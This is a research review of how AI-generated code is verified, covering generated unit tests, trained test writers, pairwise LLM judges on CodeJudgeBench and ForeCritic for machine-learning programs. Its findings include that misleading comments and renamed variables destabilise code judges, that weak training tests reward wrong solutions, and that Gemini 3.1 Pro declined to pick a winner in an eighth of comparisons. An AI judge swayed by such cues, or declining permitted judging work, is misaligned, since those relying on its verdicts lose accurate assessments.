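Ten tests is a small number, so Ficek and colleagues varied the number of tests for three of the models. The Top-1 results below again list HE-R+ first and MBPP-R+ second.

| Tests | DeepSeek-R1 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 78.4 / 69.1 | 72.4 / 65.4 | 77.5 / 61.9 |
| 10 | 83.8 / 77.5 | 78.2 / 70.1 | 79.1 / 68.5 |
| 15 | 86.2 / 79.9 | 83.7 / 68.3 | 81.4 / 70.1 |
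| 20 | 88.2 / 81.2 | 78.0 / 69.2 | 80.9 / 70.2 |
| 25 | 91.6 / 80.3 | 77.6 / 71.2 | 81.8 / 72.5 |

R1's results depended heavily on the number of tests. With five tests, it was one point ahead of the best reward model on HE-R+ and six points behind on MBPP-R+. With 25, it led by 14 points on HE-R+ and five on MBPP-R+. The distilled model improved up to 15 tests on HE-R+ and then got worse. More tests barely improved the rest of the ranking, as R1's rho on HE-R+ rose only from 0.85 with ten tests to 0.86 with 25.

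Extra tests help mainly by breaking ties. A program with a pass rate of 0.75 has a 24% chance of passing five randomly chosen tests, and so tying with the correct program, but only a 6% chance of passing ten. If the tests were random and their expected outputs right, Top-1 should be about 87% with five tests and 97% with ten. R1 scored 78.4% and 83.8% on HE-R+. The shortfall suggests that R1's tests either tended to miss the inputs on which wrong programs fail or had wrong expected outputs.

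Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, turned these two faults into a formula. Let α be the share of generated tests whose expected output is wrong. Let δ be the share that the correct program passes and a wrong program fails, taking whichever wrong program is hardest to catch. If δ is larger than α, then with *N* candidates and *K* independent tests,

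P(picking a wrong program) ≤ (*N* − 1) · e^(−*K*(δ − α)²/2)

With five candidates, δ = 0.25 and α = 0.05, the bound is about 20% for 150 tests and 1% for 300. For ten tests it exceeds 100% and is therefore uninformative, which shows how conservative it is. If α rises to 0.25, there is no guarantee for any number of tests.

The bound is conservative partly because it counts every wrong expected output in favor of the wrong program. Usually, the correct program and the wrong ones all fail such a test, so their ranking doesn't change. The test favors a wrong program only when that program gives the same wrong answer the test expects, which is most likely when the test and the program reflect the same misreading of the task. Misreadings also break the assumption of independence, since one model can repeat the same mistake in all 25 of its tests, and this may be why the gains level off.

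Giving a model more information can make the tests it writes worse. In another experiment, Ficek and colleagues put a candidate program in the prompt, with a warning that it might be wrong, and the resulting tests were worse at grading. This is probably because working out what the given code returns is easier than working out what the task requires. A model that relies on what the code returns writes tests that a wrong program passes.

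### Models trained to write tests

None of the models in that study had been trained specifically to write tests. *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), published just before R1's release, introduced CodeRM-8B, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained for this task. To create its training examples, the researchers had the much larger Llama3.1-70B write tests for problems with known solutions. They ran each test on the correct solution and used the error messages to repair tests that failed. Finally, they had a weaker model write wrong solutions and discarded tests that those solutions passed.

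To choose among candidate programs, CodeRM-8B writes up to 100 unit tests, each containing several inputs with expected outputs. A program passes a unit test only if it gets every case right, and the program that passes the most unit tests is chosen. Ma and colleagues compared this method with ArmoRM, a general-purpose scalar reward model, on programs from several models, measuring the percentage of problems solved.

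| Programs by | Benchmark | Random choice | ArmoRM | Llama3.1-70B's tests | CodeRM-8B's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | HumanEval+ | 53.6 | 62.2 | 72.0 | 72.0 |
| Llama3-8B | MBPP+ | 49.2 | 48.4 | 65.3 | 66.7 |
| Llama3-8B | LiveCodeBench | 12.0 | 13.1 | 13.3 | 15.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | HumanEval+ | 83.0 | 83.5 | 85.5 | 86.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | MBPP+ | 71.6 | 69.0 | 75.0 | 75.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | LiveCodeBench | 34.8 | 36.3 | 38.6 | 39.2 |

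CodeRM-8B matched the 70B model and beat the reward model ArmoRM throughout, though ArmoRM was not built for code. CodeRM-8B's individual tests were worse than the 70B model's, wrongly rejecting 38.6% of correct programs compared with 34.5%. Combining 100 tests by vote lowered the rate to 22.7% for CodeRM-8B and 26.0% for the 70B model. Ma and colleagues think CodeRM-8B's tests may be more varied, which would make their mistakes less likely to coincide.

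They also found that, among problems with at least one correct candidate, extra tests help most on the harder ones. Giving more tests to problems that a small classifier predicted to be hard improved results by at most about half a percentage point for the same total computation.

CVeDRL is a test writer with only 0.6 billion parameters, which Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CVeDRL*, trained by reinforcement learning. For each problem in CodeRM's training data, the model sees a correct solution and writes tests for it. It loses a point if the tests are badly formed and gains one if they are well formed. It then loses up to two more if they crash or expect an output that the correct solution doesn't give. If the tests pass, the model earns a reward based on their branch coverage *c*, the share of the code's alternative paths that they exercise:

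reward = (e^(α*c*) − 1) / (e^α − 1)

Here α is a constant, unrelated to the error rate above, that sets how steeply the reward rises. With α at 2, going from 90% to 100% coverage adds 0.21 to the reward, instead of the 0.10 it would add if the reward equaled *c*. This pushes the model to test rarely used branches, where bugs tend to go unnoticed. Tests for complicated code also get a bonus.

CVeDRL was about as good as CodeRM-8B at choosing programs. For programs written by Llama3-8B, it reached 72.14% on HumanEval+, against 72.13% for CodeRM-8B, and its largest advantage with any of the four models that wrote programs was under two points. CVeDRL also did better than Qwen3-32B, a newer general model, for all four of these models on all three benchmarks, though in one case by only 0.01 points. Shi and colleagues claim more than 20 times CodeRM-8B's inference efficiency, but they define efficiency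 as speed divided by the number of parameters. CVeDRL took 0.66 seconds per item and CodeRM-8B took 1.78, so CVeDRL was 2.7 times as fast.

The near tie is surprising given how different the two models' tests are. On HumanEval+, the correct solution passed 85.9% of CVeDRL's tests but only 32.8% of CodeRM-8B's. One reason is that CodeRM-8B's tests are longer, averaging about seven assertions to CVeDRL's 2.4, and one wrong assertion fails the whole test. Even so, CodeRM-8B's tests were about as good for choosing among candidate solutions. That fits the argument that a wrong expected output usually lowers every candidate's score equally. CVeDRL needed fewer tests, however, and stopped improving at around ten.

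CVeDRL's training rewards tests for agreeing with a correct program and covering its branches, but not for catching a wrong one. Xu and colleagues trained R1 distills of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters to write tests that agree with correct programs and catch wrong ones. Each model also learns to write programs throughout. In the first stage of training, a test earns a reward if its expected output matches the reference solution's. Training on this alone produces trivial tests, so in the second stage a test must also catch a particular wrong program that the model recently wrote. Starting with the second stage doesn't work for a small model, because it almost never earns a reward.

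The team then had each model choose among its own programs. There were 16 candidates per problem on TACO, a collection of contest problems, and 32 per problem on LiveCodeBench. The model wrote one test for each candidate, and the team ran every candidate on all the tests. They compared this method with selection by InternLM2-7B-reward, a general-purpose reward model from 2024.

| Model | Problems | Single attempt (%) | Reward model's choice (%) | Own tests' choice (%) |
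|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B distill | TACO | 5.6 | 12.7 | 5.8 |
| 1.5B, trained | TACO | 12.3 | 15.7 | 20.5 |
| 7B distill | TACO | 14.4 | 24.9 | 18.7 |
| 7B, trained | TACO | 24.1 | 31.1 | 35.4 |
| 7B distill | LiveCodeBench | 28.6 | 42.7 | 43.0 |
| 7B, trained | LiveCodeBench | 37.0 | 43.0 | 48.8 |

Before training, the distilled models' tests did clearly worse than an old general-purpose reward model on TACO, and the 1.5B model's tests were almost useless. After training, their tests did better than the reward model on both collections. Ordinary fine-tuning on tests collected in advance only brought the 7B model level with the reward model, at about 27% on TACO. The prompt for these tests also includes the candidate program, which did harm in Ficek and colleagues' experiment. Seeing the program can evidently help once training has taught the model to look for the program's faults, which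 is possible because the reference solution is available during training.

### Harder problems and real code

HumanEval and MBPP are easy for current models, as Ficek and colleagues acknowledge in calling for harder benchmarks. The wrong programs for these benchmarks are also easy to catch, because many contain mistakes that a standard checklist of edge cases covers, such as mishandling negative numbers, duplicates or the last element of a list. LiveCodeBench, which collects recent contest problems, is harder. CodeRM-8B's tests raised Llama3-8B's score by 18 points on HumanEval+ but by only three on LiveCodeBench, or about five of its 168 problems.

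Models also struggle to write tests for code from real projects. *Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions* (2025) asked models for tests of 3,909 Python functions. On average, only 41.3% of the tests were accurate. The tests caught 40.2% of the small bugs planted in the code and exercised 30.2% of the branches. Across models, the correlation between skill at writing these tests and skill at writing code was 0.79. The problems a model can't solve are therefore likely to be those it can't test, which makes it harder to grade programs at the limit of its ability. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) cites earlier work in which often 34% to 62% of generated unit tests were invalid. It checks tests and candidate programs against each other and keeps those that agree. This method needs no reference solution, but it could keep a test and a program that share the same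 misreading of the problem.

Writing a test involves choosing an input and stating the right output, and hard problems make both more difficult. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) had four models, including R1, predict the output of given programs. They were right more than 85% of the time, but they failed about twice as often on edge cases as on ordinary inputs. A test writer works from a description instead of a program, so the tasks differ, but the edge cases that best expose a wrong program are probably also the ones where the expected output is most often wrong. In terms of Xu and colleagues' formula, trying to raise δ also raises α.

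Finding an input that exposes a bug can be as hard as solving the problem. *CodeHacker* (2026) makes this point about programming contests, where participants who try to break one another's solutions need to understand the algorithm's assumptions. He, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *HARDTESTGEN*, likewise note that a wrong program that looks correct may fail only on carefully handwritten edge cases, which are difficult to generate automatically.

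Even established test suites let many wrong programs through. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) took model-written solutions that had passed LiveCodeBench's private tests and submitted them to LeetCode's own judge, which rejected 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones. The paper also reports a method for building better suites that combines human expertise with a language model's reasoning. This method achieved a detection rate of 90.6%, but only 32.6% on verifier accuracy, a stricter measure.

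Reward models also struggle with hard problems, so these weaknesses don't show which approach is better. In early 2026, Zhu and colleagues compared methods for choosing among eight programs per LiveCodeBench problem. CURE, which trains a model to write both code and tests, reached 43.6%, while an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model reached 37.7%. Their own code reward model, CodeScaler, performed about as well as the test-based methods with a tenth of the delay. Generated tests therefore did better in 2025 partly because the reward models of that time were weaker.

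*Benchmarking Code Verification Strategies with LLMs-as-a-judge*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, found that writing tests and directly predicting whether a program is correct both struggle on harder problems, but that combining them consistently beats either one alone. It also found that a model writes more accurate and more varied tests when it writes them in sequence, seeing the earlier ones, than when it writes each independently.

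## Reasoning models choosing between two solutions

Much of the lead that test-writing models have over reward models comes from running the tests. A judge that picks between two programs by reading them has no execution results, so any lead must come from how well it reads. On contest problems, reasoning models are also clearly ahead at this task. In the main comparison, from 2025, the best reasoning model picked the correct answer 82.1% of the time, compared with 67.7% for DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter R1 distill, 55.3% for AceCodeRM-32B, and 50% for guessing. On machine-learning programs, however, a small model trained on execution results did much better than general reasoning models in October 2026.

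### How CodeJudgeBench works

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built *CodeJudgeBench* from 5,352 pairs of answers across three tasks, with one correct answer and one wrong answer in each pair. They took 1,055 contest problems published between May 2023 and April 2025 from LiveCodeBench and had strong models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answer them several times.

| Task | Pairs | What the judge reads | What makes an answer correct |
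|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | 2,103 | The problem and two programs | It passes every LiveCodeBench test |
| Code repair | 2,409 | The problem, a faulty program, its error message and two repaired versions | It passes every LiveCodeBench test |
| Test generation | 840 | The problem and two tests with different inputs | Its expected output is right |

These pairs are harder than the ones Ficek and colleagues used, because the wrong programs are strong models' real attempts at a solution instead of deliberately flawed ones, and a program counts as wrong if it fails even one test. Both answers in a pair also come from the same model, so a judge can't succeed by recognizing which answer came from a better model.

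The general models were prompted to write their own solution first, compare the two candidates with it, and choose one, with no ties allowed. This prompt came from an earlier benchmark, *JudgeBench* by Tan et al. Models trained as judges used their own prompts. Each pair appeared twice, once in each order, and the reported accuracy is the average. AceCodeRM scored the two answers separately, and the higher-scoring answer counted as its choice.

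Tan et al. found that many strong models, such as GPT-4o, did only slightly better than guessing on JudgeBench's mix of subjects. By mid-2025, the benchmark had become too easy, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly perfect on its coding problems.

*Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* found that LiveCodeBench's tests let many faulty programs through, so some of the labels in CodeJudgeBench are probably wrong. Some pairs may contain two wrong programs, in which case no judge could reliably pick the one labelled correct.

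### Reasoning models against AceCodeRM

Jiang and colleagues tested 26 judges. The table gives the accuracy of 13 of them in percent, with the simple average of the three tasks in the last column.

| Judge | Type | Code generation | Code repair | Test generation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | reasoning | 82.0 | 84.9 | 79.5 | 82.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | reasoning | 79.2 | 83.3 | 77.3 | 79.9 |
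| QwQ-32B | reasoning | 76.9 | 78.2 | 74.1 | 76.4 |
| R1-0528-Distill-Qwen3-8B | reasoning | 71.6 | 71.8 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | reasoning | 67.1 | 69.6 | 66.4 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | reasoning | 71.2 | 71.5 | 54.1 | 65.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | reasoning | 64.2 | 69.0 | 61.0 | 64.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no long reasoning | 58.3 | 65.9 | 53.2 | 59.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | no long reasoning | 58.9 | 61.3 | 51.5 | 57.2 |
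| Self-Taught-70B | trained judge | 57.4 | 59.9 | 51.7 | 56.4 |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | trained judge | 59.5 | 59.3 | 49.2 | 56.0 |
| AceCodeRM-32B | scalar reward model | 57.8 | 51.5 | 56.6 | 55.3 |
| AceCodeRM-7B | scalar reward model | 54.0 | 45.6 | 59.2 | 52.9 |

The 32-billion-parameter distilled model beat AceCodeRM-32B by 9 points on code generation, 10 on test generation and 18 on code repair. Each task had hundreds or thousands of pairs, so gaps this large can't be due to chance.

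Reasoning is the most likely cause. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which doesn't write a long chain of thought, averaged 57.2%, only two points above AceCodeRM-32B and more than ten below the distill. When the same distill wrote tests, it did no better overall than ordinary models of its size. A long chain of thought therefore seems to matter more when the code isn't run, perhaps because the judge has to trace the program's steps itself. Size mattered less. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model from 2025, beat both 70-billion-parameter judges in the table.

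Surprisingly, AceCodeRM-7B was better at choosing between two tests than Qwen3-8B and every judge without long reasoning, even though its training data consisted of programs. The newer 8-billion-parameter distill, which DeepSeek built on Qwen3-8B using a May 2025 update of R1, scored 9 points higher than Qwen3-8B on this task and almost the same on the other two tasks.

AceCodeRM was the only scalar reward model among the 26 judges, and its training suited it poorly to these pairs. It was trained on pairs with wide gaps in pass rate, while a wrong program in CodeJudgeBench may fail only one test out of many. The benchmark has no results for stronger reward models, such as Skywork-Reward-V2 and Themis-RM. The comparison therefore shows that reasoning models beat AceCodeRM at this job, but not that they beat reward models in general.

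The full DeepSeek-R1 was not among the judges either. Jiang and colleagues tested only the three distills listed above.

### Easy and hard pairs

The widest gap between the two 32-billion-parameter models is on easy code repairs, where the distilled model scored 97.3% and AceCodeRM-32B scored 50.4%. AceCodeRM-7B scored 37.4%, which is below chance, so it must have favored some feature that was more common in the wrong repairs. AceCodeRM was not trained on anything like this task, in which the prompt contains a faulty program and an error message.

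On hard pairs the order reverses, as the results for code generation show.

| Judge | Easy (%) | Medium (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.9 | 90.0 | 62.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 95.2 | 76.9 | 36.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 76.4 | 62.3 | 41.8 |
| AceCodeRM-32B | 70.3 | 55.2 | 49.2 |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 59.5 | 52.1 | 50.7 |

Jiang and colleagues defined a pair's difficulty by the share of top-performing judges that chose correctly, so strong judges are bound to do badly on hard pairs. The results on those pairs therefore don't establish that reward models are better at difficult comparisons.

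A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose five judges each choose correctly 70% of the time and make their mistakes at random, so no pair is harder than any other. Call a pair hard if at most two of the five judges get it right, and easy if at least four do. The judges will average 36% on the hard pairs and 86% on the easy ones. A sixth judge with the same skill but unrelated mistakes would score 70% on both.

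This can affect R1-Distill-Qwen-32B even if it wasn't one of the judges that defined difficulty, as long as it makes similar mistakes, which is likely for a model that reasons in a similar way. Even Qwen2.5-Coder-32B fell below 50% on the hard pairs, so language models of different kinds seem to choose the same wrong programs. AceCodeRM scored about 50%, which is no better than chance, so the hard pairs can't show that it is better at difficult comparisons.

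The same definition inflates the gap on easy pairs, which are the ones that strong judges got right. The overall figures avoid this problem because they include every pair. In those figures, the distill's lead on code repair is 18 points instead of 47, which is still the widest gap of any task.

Which model wrote the code also affects how hard a pair is to judge. In code generation, 53% of the pairs written by Gemini 2.5 Pro were hard, compared with 22% of those written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Stronger coding models probably make subtler mistakes, so a judge's accuracy may fall as the models it grades improve.

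### Training to judge and training to solve

Three of the other judges started from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and received different further training, so comparing them helps show the effect of that training. The second column below shows how often each model solved LiveCodeBench problems itself, as reported in *AceReason-Nemotron* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The remaining columns show its accuracy as a judge.

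| Model | Solves problems (%) | Code generation | Code repair | Test generation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 53.1 | 64.2 | 69.0 | 61.0 | 64.7 |
| RM-R1-14B (trained to judge) | – | 65.5 | 67.8 | 56.0 | 63.1 |
| DeepCoder-14B (trained to write code) | 57.9 | 65.9 | 68.5 | 63.5 | 66.0 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B (trained on math, then code) | 61.1 | 72.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 73.9 |

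*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains the distilled model as a reward model that reasons about two answers before choosing one. On a math or coding task, the model first solves the problem itself, and on a conversational task it first writes a list of criteria. The model is then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for the right choice and −1 for the wrong one.

This training worked well on general benchmarks. RM-R1-14B averaged 79.6% across three of them, against 77.1% for NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter reward model. The 32-billion-parameter version reached 74.1% on the coding part of one benchmark, where the previous best was 63%. In CodeJudgeBench, however, RM-R1-14B did slightly worse than the distilled model it was trained from, mainly because it was worse at choosing between tests. The drop was larger for the 32-billion-parameter version, from 67.7% to 62.6%.

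Jiang and colleagues suggest that judges' training data contains too little code. RM-R1 learned from 8,000 code pairs, about 10,000 math pairs and a larger set of mostly general preferences. *Aletheia*'s distills differ because they learned only from verdicts about code. The reward may be another reason. A judge that guesses is right half the time, so training also reinforces faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right verdict. RM-R1 used its own prompt and the untouched distill used JudgeBench's, so the comparison is not exact.

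NVIDIA made AceReason by training the distill on about 49,000 math problems and then on 8,520 coding problems, without training it to judge. It rewarded the model only for a correct final answer or a program that passed every test, which a model can rarely achieve by luck. AceReason's average score as a judge rose by 9 points, and its largest gain, 14 points, was in choosing between tests. That task requires working out the exact output for a given input, which is much like solving a math problem. The math stage alone also made the model better at writing code, but there are no results for that intermediate version as a judge.

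DeepCoder's training improved its coding by 5 points but its judging by only about one point. Weak tests may be part of the reason. The AceReason team examined the coding problems used to train DeepCoder and found wrong solutions that passed all the selected tests. A model rewarded for such solutions could learn to overlook the corner cases that a judge needs to check.

Otherwise, models that solve more problems tend to be better judges. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B solved 57.2% of the LiveCodeBench problems and averaged 67.7% as a judge, while QwQ-32B solved 63.4% and averaged 76.4%. This makes sense when the prompt asks for a solution first, since a correct solution gives the judge something reliable to compare the candidates with. The full R1 solved 65.9%, so it would probably have judged at least as well as QwQ-32B, though this is an extrapolation from a handful of models.

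### Order, authorship and comments

Swapping the order of the two answers changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 percentage points. Suppose a judge is right 74% of the time when the correct answer comes first and 60% when it comes second. Its average accuracy is 67%, but its verdict depends on the order for at least 14 of every 100 pairs. The number could be higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the accuracy figures.

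The direction of the position bias varied. RM-R1-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet favored the second answer in all three tasks. Qwen3-32B did better on code generation when the correct program came first, and better on code repair when it came second. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected. Showing every pair in both orders removes the average bias, but it doubles the number of judgments and requires a rule for cases where the two verdicts disagree. Scalar reward models don't have a position bias because they score each answer separately.

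Judges' accuracy also varied with the model that wrote the code. When 12 judges saw only the code, they averaged 79.5% on programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 62.1% on those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Jiang and colleagues argue that accuracy should be the same for every model's code, since correctness is objective. But it could differ simply because some models' mistakes are harder to find. The gaps between judges also changed, which is better evidence that something else matters. QwQ-32B beat RM-R1-32B by 15 points on Claude's programs and by only two on Gemini's.

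The text around the code also influences judges. The same 12 judges averaged 71.4% when they saw the author's whole response, 70.3% when they saw only the code and 69.3% when the comments were removed too. Explanations can help a judge understand what a program is meant to do, but the judge may also rely on them instead of the program. The version of *CodeJudgeBench* published at the ACL conference in July 2026 (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that misleading comments and changes to variable names made all the models' judgments unstable. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues) found similar effects from names, comments and formatting, even when judges were told to write test cases first, so writing tests without running them evidently provides little protection.

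### Beating every wrong candidate

To pick the best of several programs, a judge must be right in several comparisons in a row. In their best-of-5 test, Jiang and colleagues sampled five programs per problem and had the judge compare each correct program with every wrong one. The judge got credit only if it chose the correct program every time. If a judge is right in 67% of comparisons and its mistakes are independent, it will choose a correct program over four wrong ones only 20% of the time (0.67⁴). At 90% accuracy, it will do so 66% of the time.

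| Judge | Programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet (%) | Programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.9 | 42.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 73.7 | 37.5 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 73.5 | 44.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 65.2 | 37.2 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 61.1 | 29.9 |
| R1-0528-Distill-Qwen3-8B | 60.2 | 30.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 57.7 | 26.5 |
| RM-R1-14B | 52.6 | 32.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 52.2 | 26.2 |
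| RM-R1-32B | 51.0 | 39.4 |

No judge reached 45% on Gemini's programs. AceReason, which had beaten Qwen3-14B on single pairs, fell behind it here, probably because of its order bias. A bias that has little effect on one pair has more chances to distort the result when a program has to win several comparisons.

The results for RM-R1 only partly support the earlier finding that training to judge did harm. On Gemini's programs, RM-R1-32B did better than any other open model and beat the distilled model it was trained from by 13 points. On Claude's programs, it scored 7 points lower than that distilled model. Training to judge may have helped or hurt depending on the kind of mistake.

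AceCodeRM has no best-of-5 result, so this test can't show whether the distills keep their lead over a scalar reward model. The reward model would have one advantage, since it only has to give a correct program its highest score, while a judge has to get each comparison right.

Comparing programs side by side still worked better than having the same judges score them one at a time, which often produced ties. Other work suggests that the advantage of comparison extends beyond finding bugs. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether a judge could tell how capable models were from tasks they had all solved correctly. Pairwise comparisons predicted the models' performance on harder tasks with an average squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.01 when the judge scored one transcript at a time. A judge can evidently detect differences in quality between two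 correct answers, but this one also read the models' reasoning, and its error on coding tasks more than tripled without that reasoning.

### When reading the code isn't enough

The judges in CodeJudgeBench all date from mid-2025 or earlier, and the newer pairwise tests use different kinds of programs. In *3DCodeBench* (2026), models write programs that build 3D objects, and people vote on the results. Among votes with a clear winner, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the voters 67.4% of the time when it read the two programs and 74.4% when it saw images of the objects. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the larger model, agreed only 59.6% of the time from the code, partly because it declined to pick a winner in an eighth of all cases and each refusal counted as a mistake. These figures measure agreement with human taste, so they can't be compared with accuracy on contest problems, but they do show that a newer model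 isn't necessarily a good judge of what a program will produce.

*BigCodeArena* (2025) compared language models' judgments with about 4,700 human votes on pairs of programs and found that the models were generally more accurate when they saw the execution results. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) applies the same idea to websites, giving the judge each site's source code and a record of someone using it. It tests both an off-the-shelf language model and a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. The off-the-shelf model needs no training data, the paper notes, but a reward model trained on enough examples from the same field can be more accurate and cheaper to run.

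An agent working on a data-science problem may write dozens of programs, each of which trains a model for hours before it produces a score. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a judge could pick the better of two such programs before either was run. They collected 895 programs that agents had written for 26 tasks and formed 18,438 pairs with known winners. The judge read the task, both programs and a report describing the data.

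DeepSeek-V3.2, a later model from the company behind R1, chose correctly 61.5% of the time with reasoning on, and GPT-5.1 scored 58.8%. Always picking the more complicated program scored 50.8%. On a smaller set of pairs, reasoning raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 55.9% to 61.3%. Removing the data report lowered accuracy to 56.7%, so the judge's performance depended on information about the data as well as the code. When DeepSeek ranked several programs at once, it put the best one first only 31.1% of the time, and its rankings had a Spearman's rho of about 0.23.

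### ForeCritic: learning from programs that ran

In October 2026, Lee, Yang and colleagues trained ForeCritic, a critic with 9 billion parameters, on the same collection (*Predict the Reward, Not the World*). It reads the task, the data report and both programs in a single pass, then outputs the probability that each program would win, without writing any reasoning. Unlike a scalar reward model, it can compare the two programs directly.

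Training minimized the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual winner, as the Bradley-Terry loss does. It used 5,000 pairs and took about four hours on eight GPUs. The table compares ForeCritic with Kev-9B, the general decision model it started from.

| Test pairs | Kev-9B (%) | ForeCritic (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 12,438 pairs | 54.5 | 79.4 |
| At least one program not seen in training (5,996) | 54.1 | 77.2 |
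| Neither program seen in training (501) | 48.1 | 71.5 |
| Average over the 26 tasks | 54.6 | 72.7 |

The 79.4% overstates how well ForeCritic would do on new programs. Most test pairs include a program that also appeared in training, so the model could have learned whether that program tended to win or lose. On the 501 pairs in which both programs were new, it scored 71.5%. That is still well above DeepSeek-V3.2's 61.5%, although DeepSeek was scored on the full collection and the 501 pairs may be harder than average. All 26 tasks also appeared in training, so none of these figures measures how well ForeCritic handles an unfamiliar task.

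The team ran one small test on 91 pairs of programs from ten tasks in a different benchmark, with each pair judged in both orders. ForeCritic was right 70.3% of the time, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a newer general model, was right 63.7% of the time. With so few pairs, the difference is too small to rule out chance.

Lee and colleagues explain the result with a simple limit. Suppose that, given everything a judge can read, program A has a probability η of winning. If the judge picks A with probability *p*, its chance of being right is

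*p*η + (1 − *p*)(1 − η)

With η = 0.7, always picking A gives 70% accuracy, while picking it 90% of the time gives 66%. No amount of reasoning can raise accuracy above 70%. Unlike real execution, reasoning about how a program would run adds no new evidence about the result. ForeCritic learned from thousands of real executions.

This limit affects the two kinds of program differently. For a contest problem, the task and the code determine whether the program is correct, so η is always 0 or 1 and a judge that reasons well enough could in principle always be right. The result of a machine-learning program also depends on data the judge has not seen, so experience of what tends to work on such data is more useful. Training on past runs is a direct way to provide that experience.

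Reasoning can still help judge machine-learning programs despite the theorem, because real judges fall short of the limit and reasoning can bring them closer to it. Lee and colleagues found that reasoning raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B by only 0.3 points, from 52.8% to 53.1%, but they limited the model to 1,024 thinking tokens. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained more than five points from reasoning in the earlier study. No one trained a reasoning model on the same 5,000 pairs, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of the training data from the effect of answering without reasoning.

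ForeCritic's probabilities were also close to its actual accuracy. When it gave its choice a probability of at least 0.9, which it did for 38% of pairs, it was right 95.2% of the time. An agent can therefore accept the confident choices and run the programs for the remaining pairs.

The team put ForeCritic into three machine-learning agents and tested them on ten tasks. In two of the agents, AIDE and ML-Master, it replaced nearly all the test runs. AIDE's average time per task fell from 3,164 to 725 seconds and ML-Master's from 3,711 to 497, while their average scores dropped by less than 0.01. In the third, ForeAgent, it replaced a language-model judge, and the average score rose from 0.527 to 0.607. A different fast model, right on only 56% of pairs, lowered the average scores of all three agents, with AIDE's falling from 0.600 to 0.499. Each agent had only one run per task, and the tasks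 use different scoring scales, so the averages are only rough.

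## Scoring solutions singly, and on qualities other than correctness

Scoring each program alone takes much less compute than comparing programs in pairs, but reasoning models are less accurate when they do it. How much less accurate depends on the model and on how the benchmark counts ties. On a large benchmark from May 2026, scalar reward models beat reasoning reward models by wide margins, especially when judging a program's speed, memory use, readability and security, but the benchmark has no results for general reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1.

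### Ties on a five-point scale

A judge that writes its score as text usually picks a whole number from a short scale, so two programs that differ only in one boundary check can easily both get a 4. Jiang and colleagues measured how often such ties occur by having ten reasoning models score the programs in CodeJudgeBench's code-generation pairs one at a time, from 1 to 5. The program with the higher score counted as the model's choice. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B chose the correct program in 21.1% of pairs and the wrong one in 31.5%, and gave both the same score in 47.5%.

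The table shows seven of the ten models. The fourth column of figures gives the accuracy each model would have if ties were broken at random, and the last column gives its accuracy when it compared the same kind of pairs side by side.

| Judge | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Tied (%) | Ties split evenly (%) | Side by side (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 46.1 | 7.3 | 46.6 | 69.4 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.5 | 7.6 | 46.9 | 68.9 | 72.4 |
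| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 41.8 | 12.4 | 45.8 | 64.7 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.7 | 9.7 | 51.6 | 64.5 | 71.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 23.8 | 15.7 | 60.4 | 54.1 | 64.2 |
| R1-0528-Distill-Qwen3-8B | 32.5 | 30.8 | 36.7 | 50.9 | 71.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.1 | 31.5 | 47.5 | 44.8 | 67.1 |

Jiang and colleagues attribute the ties to the lack of a direct comparison, since a judge that sees only one program cannot tell which of two similar programs deserves the extra point. They add that graded scores are a poor fit for correctness because a program is either correct or not. But each pair contains one correct program and one wrong one, so a judge that could reliably tell right from wrong would never score them equally. The ties must therefore come partly from the judge missing bugs or finding fault with correct code.

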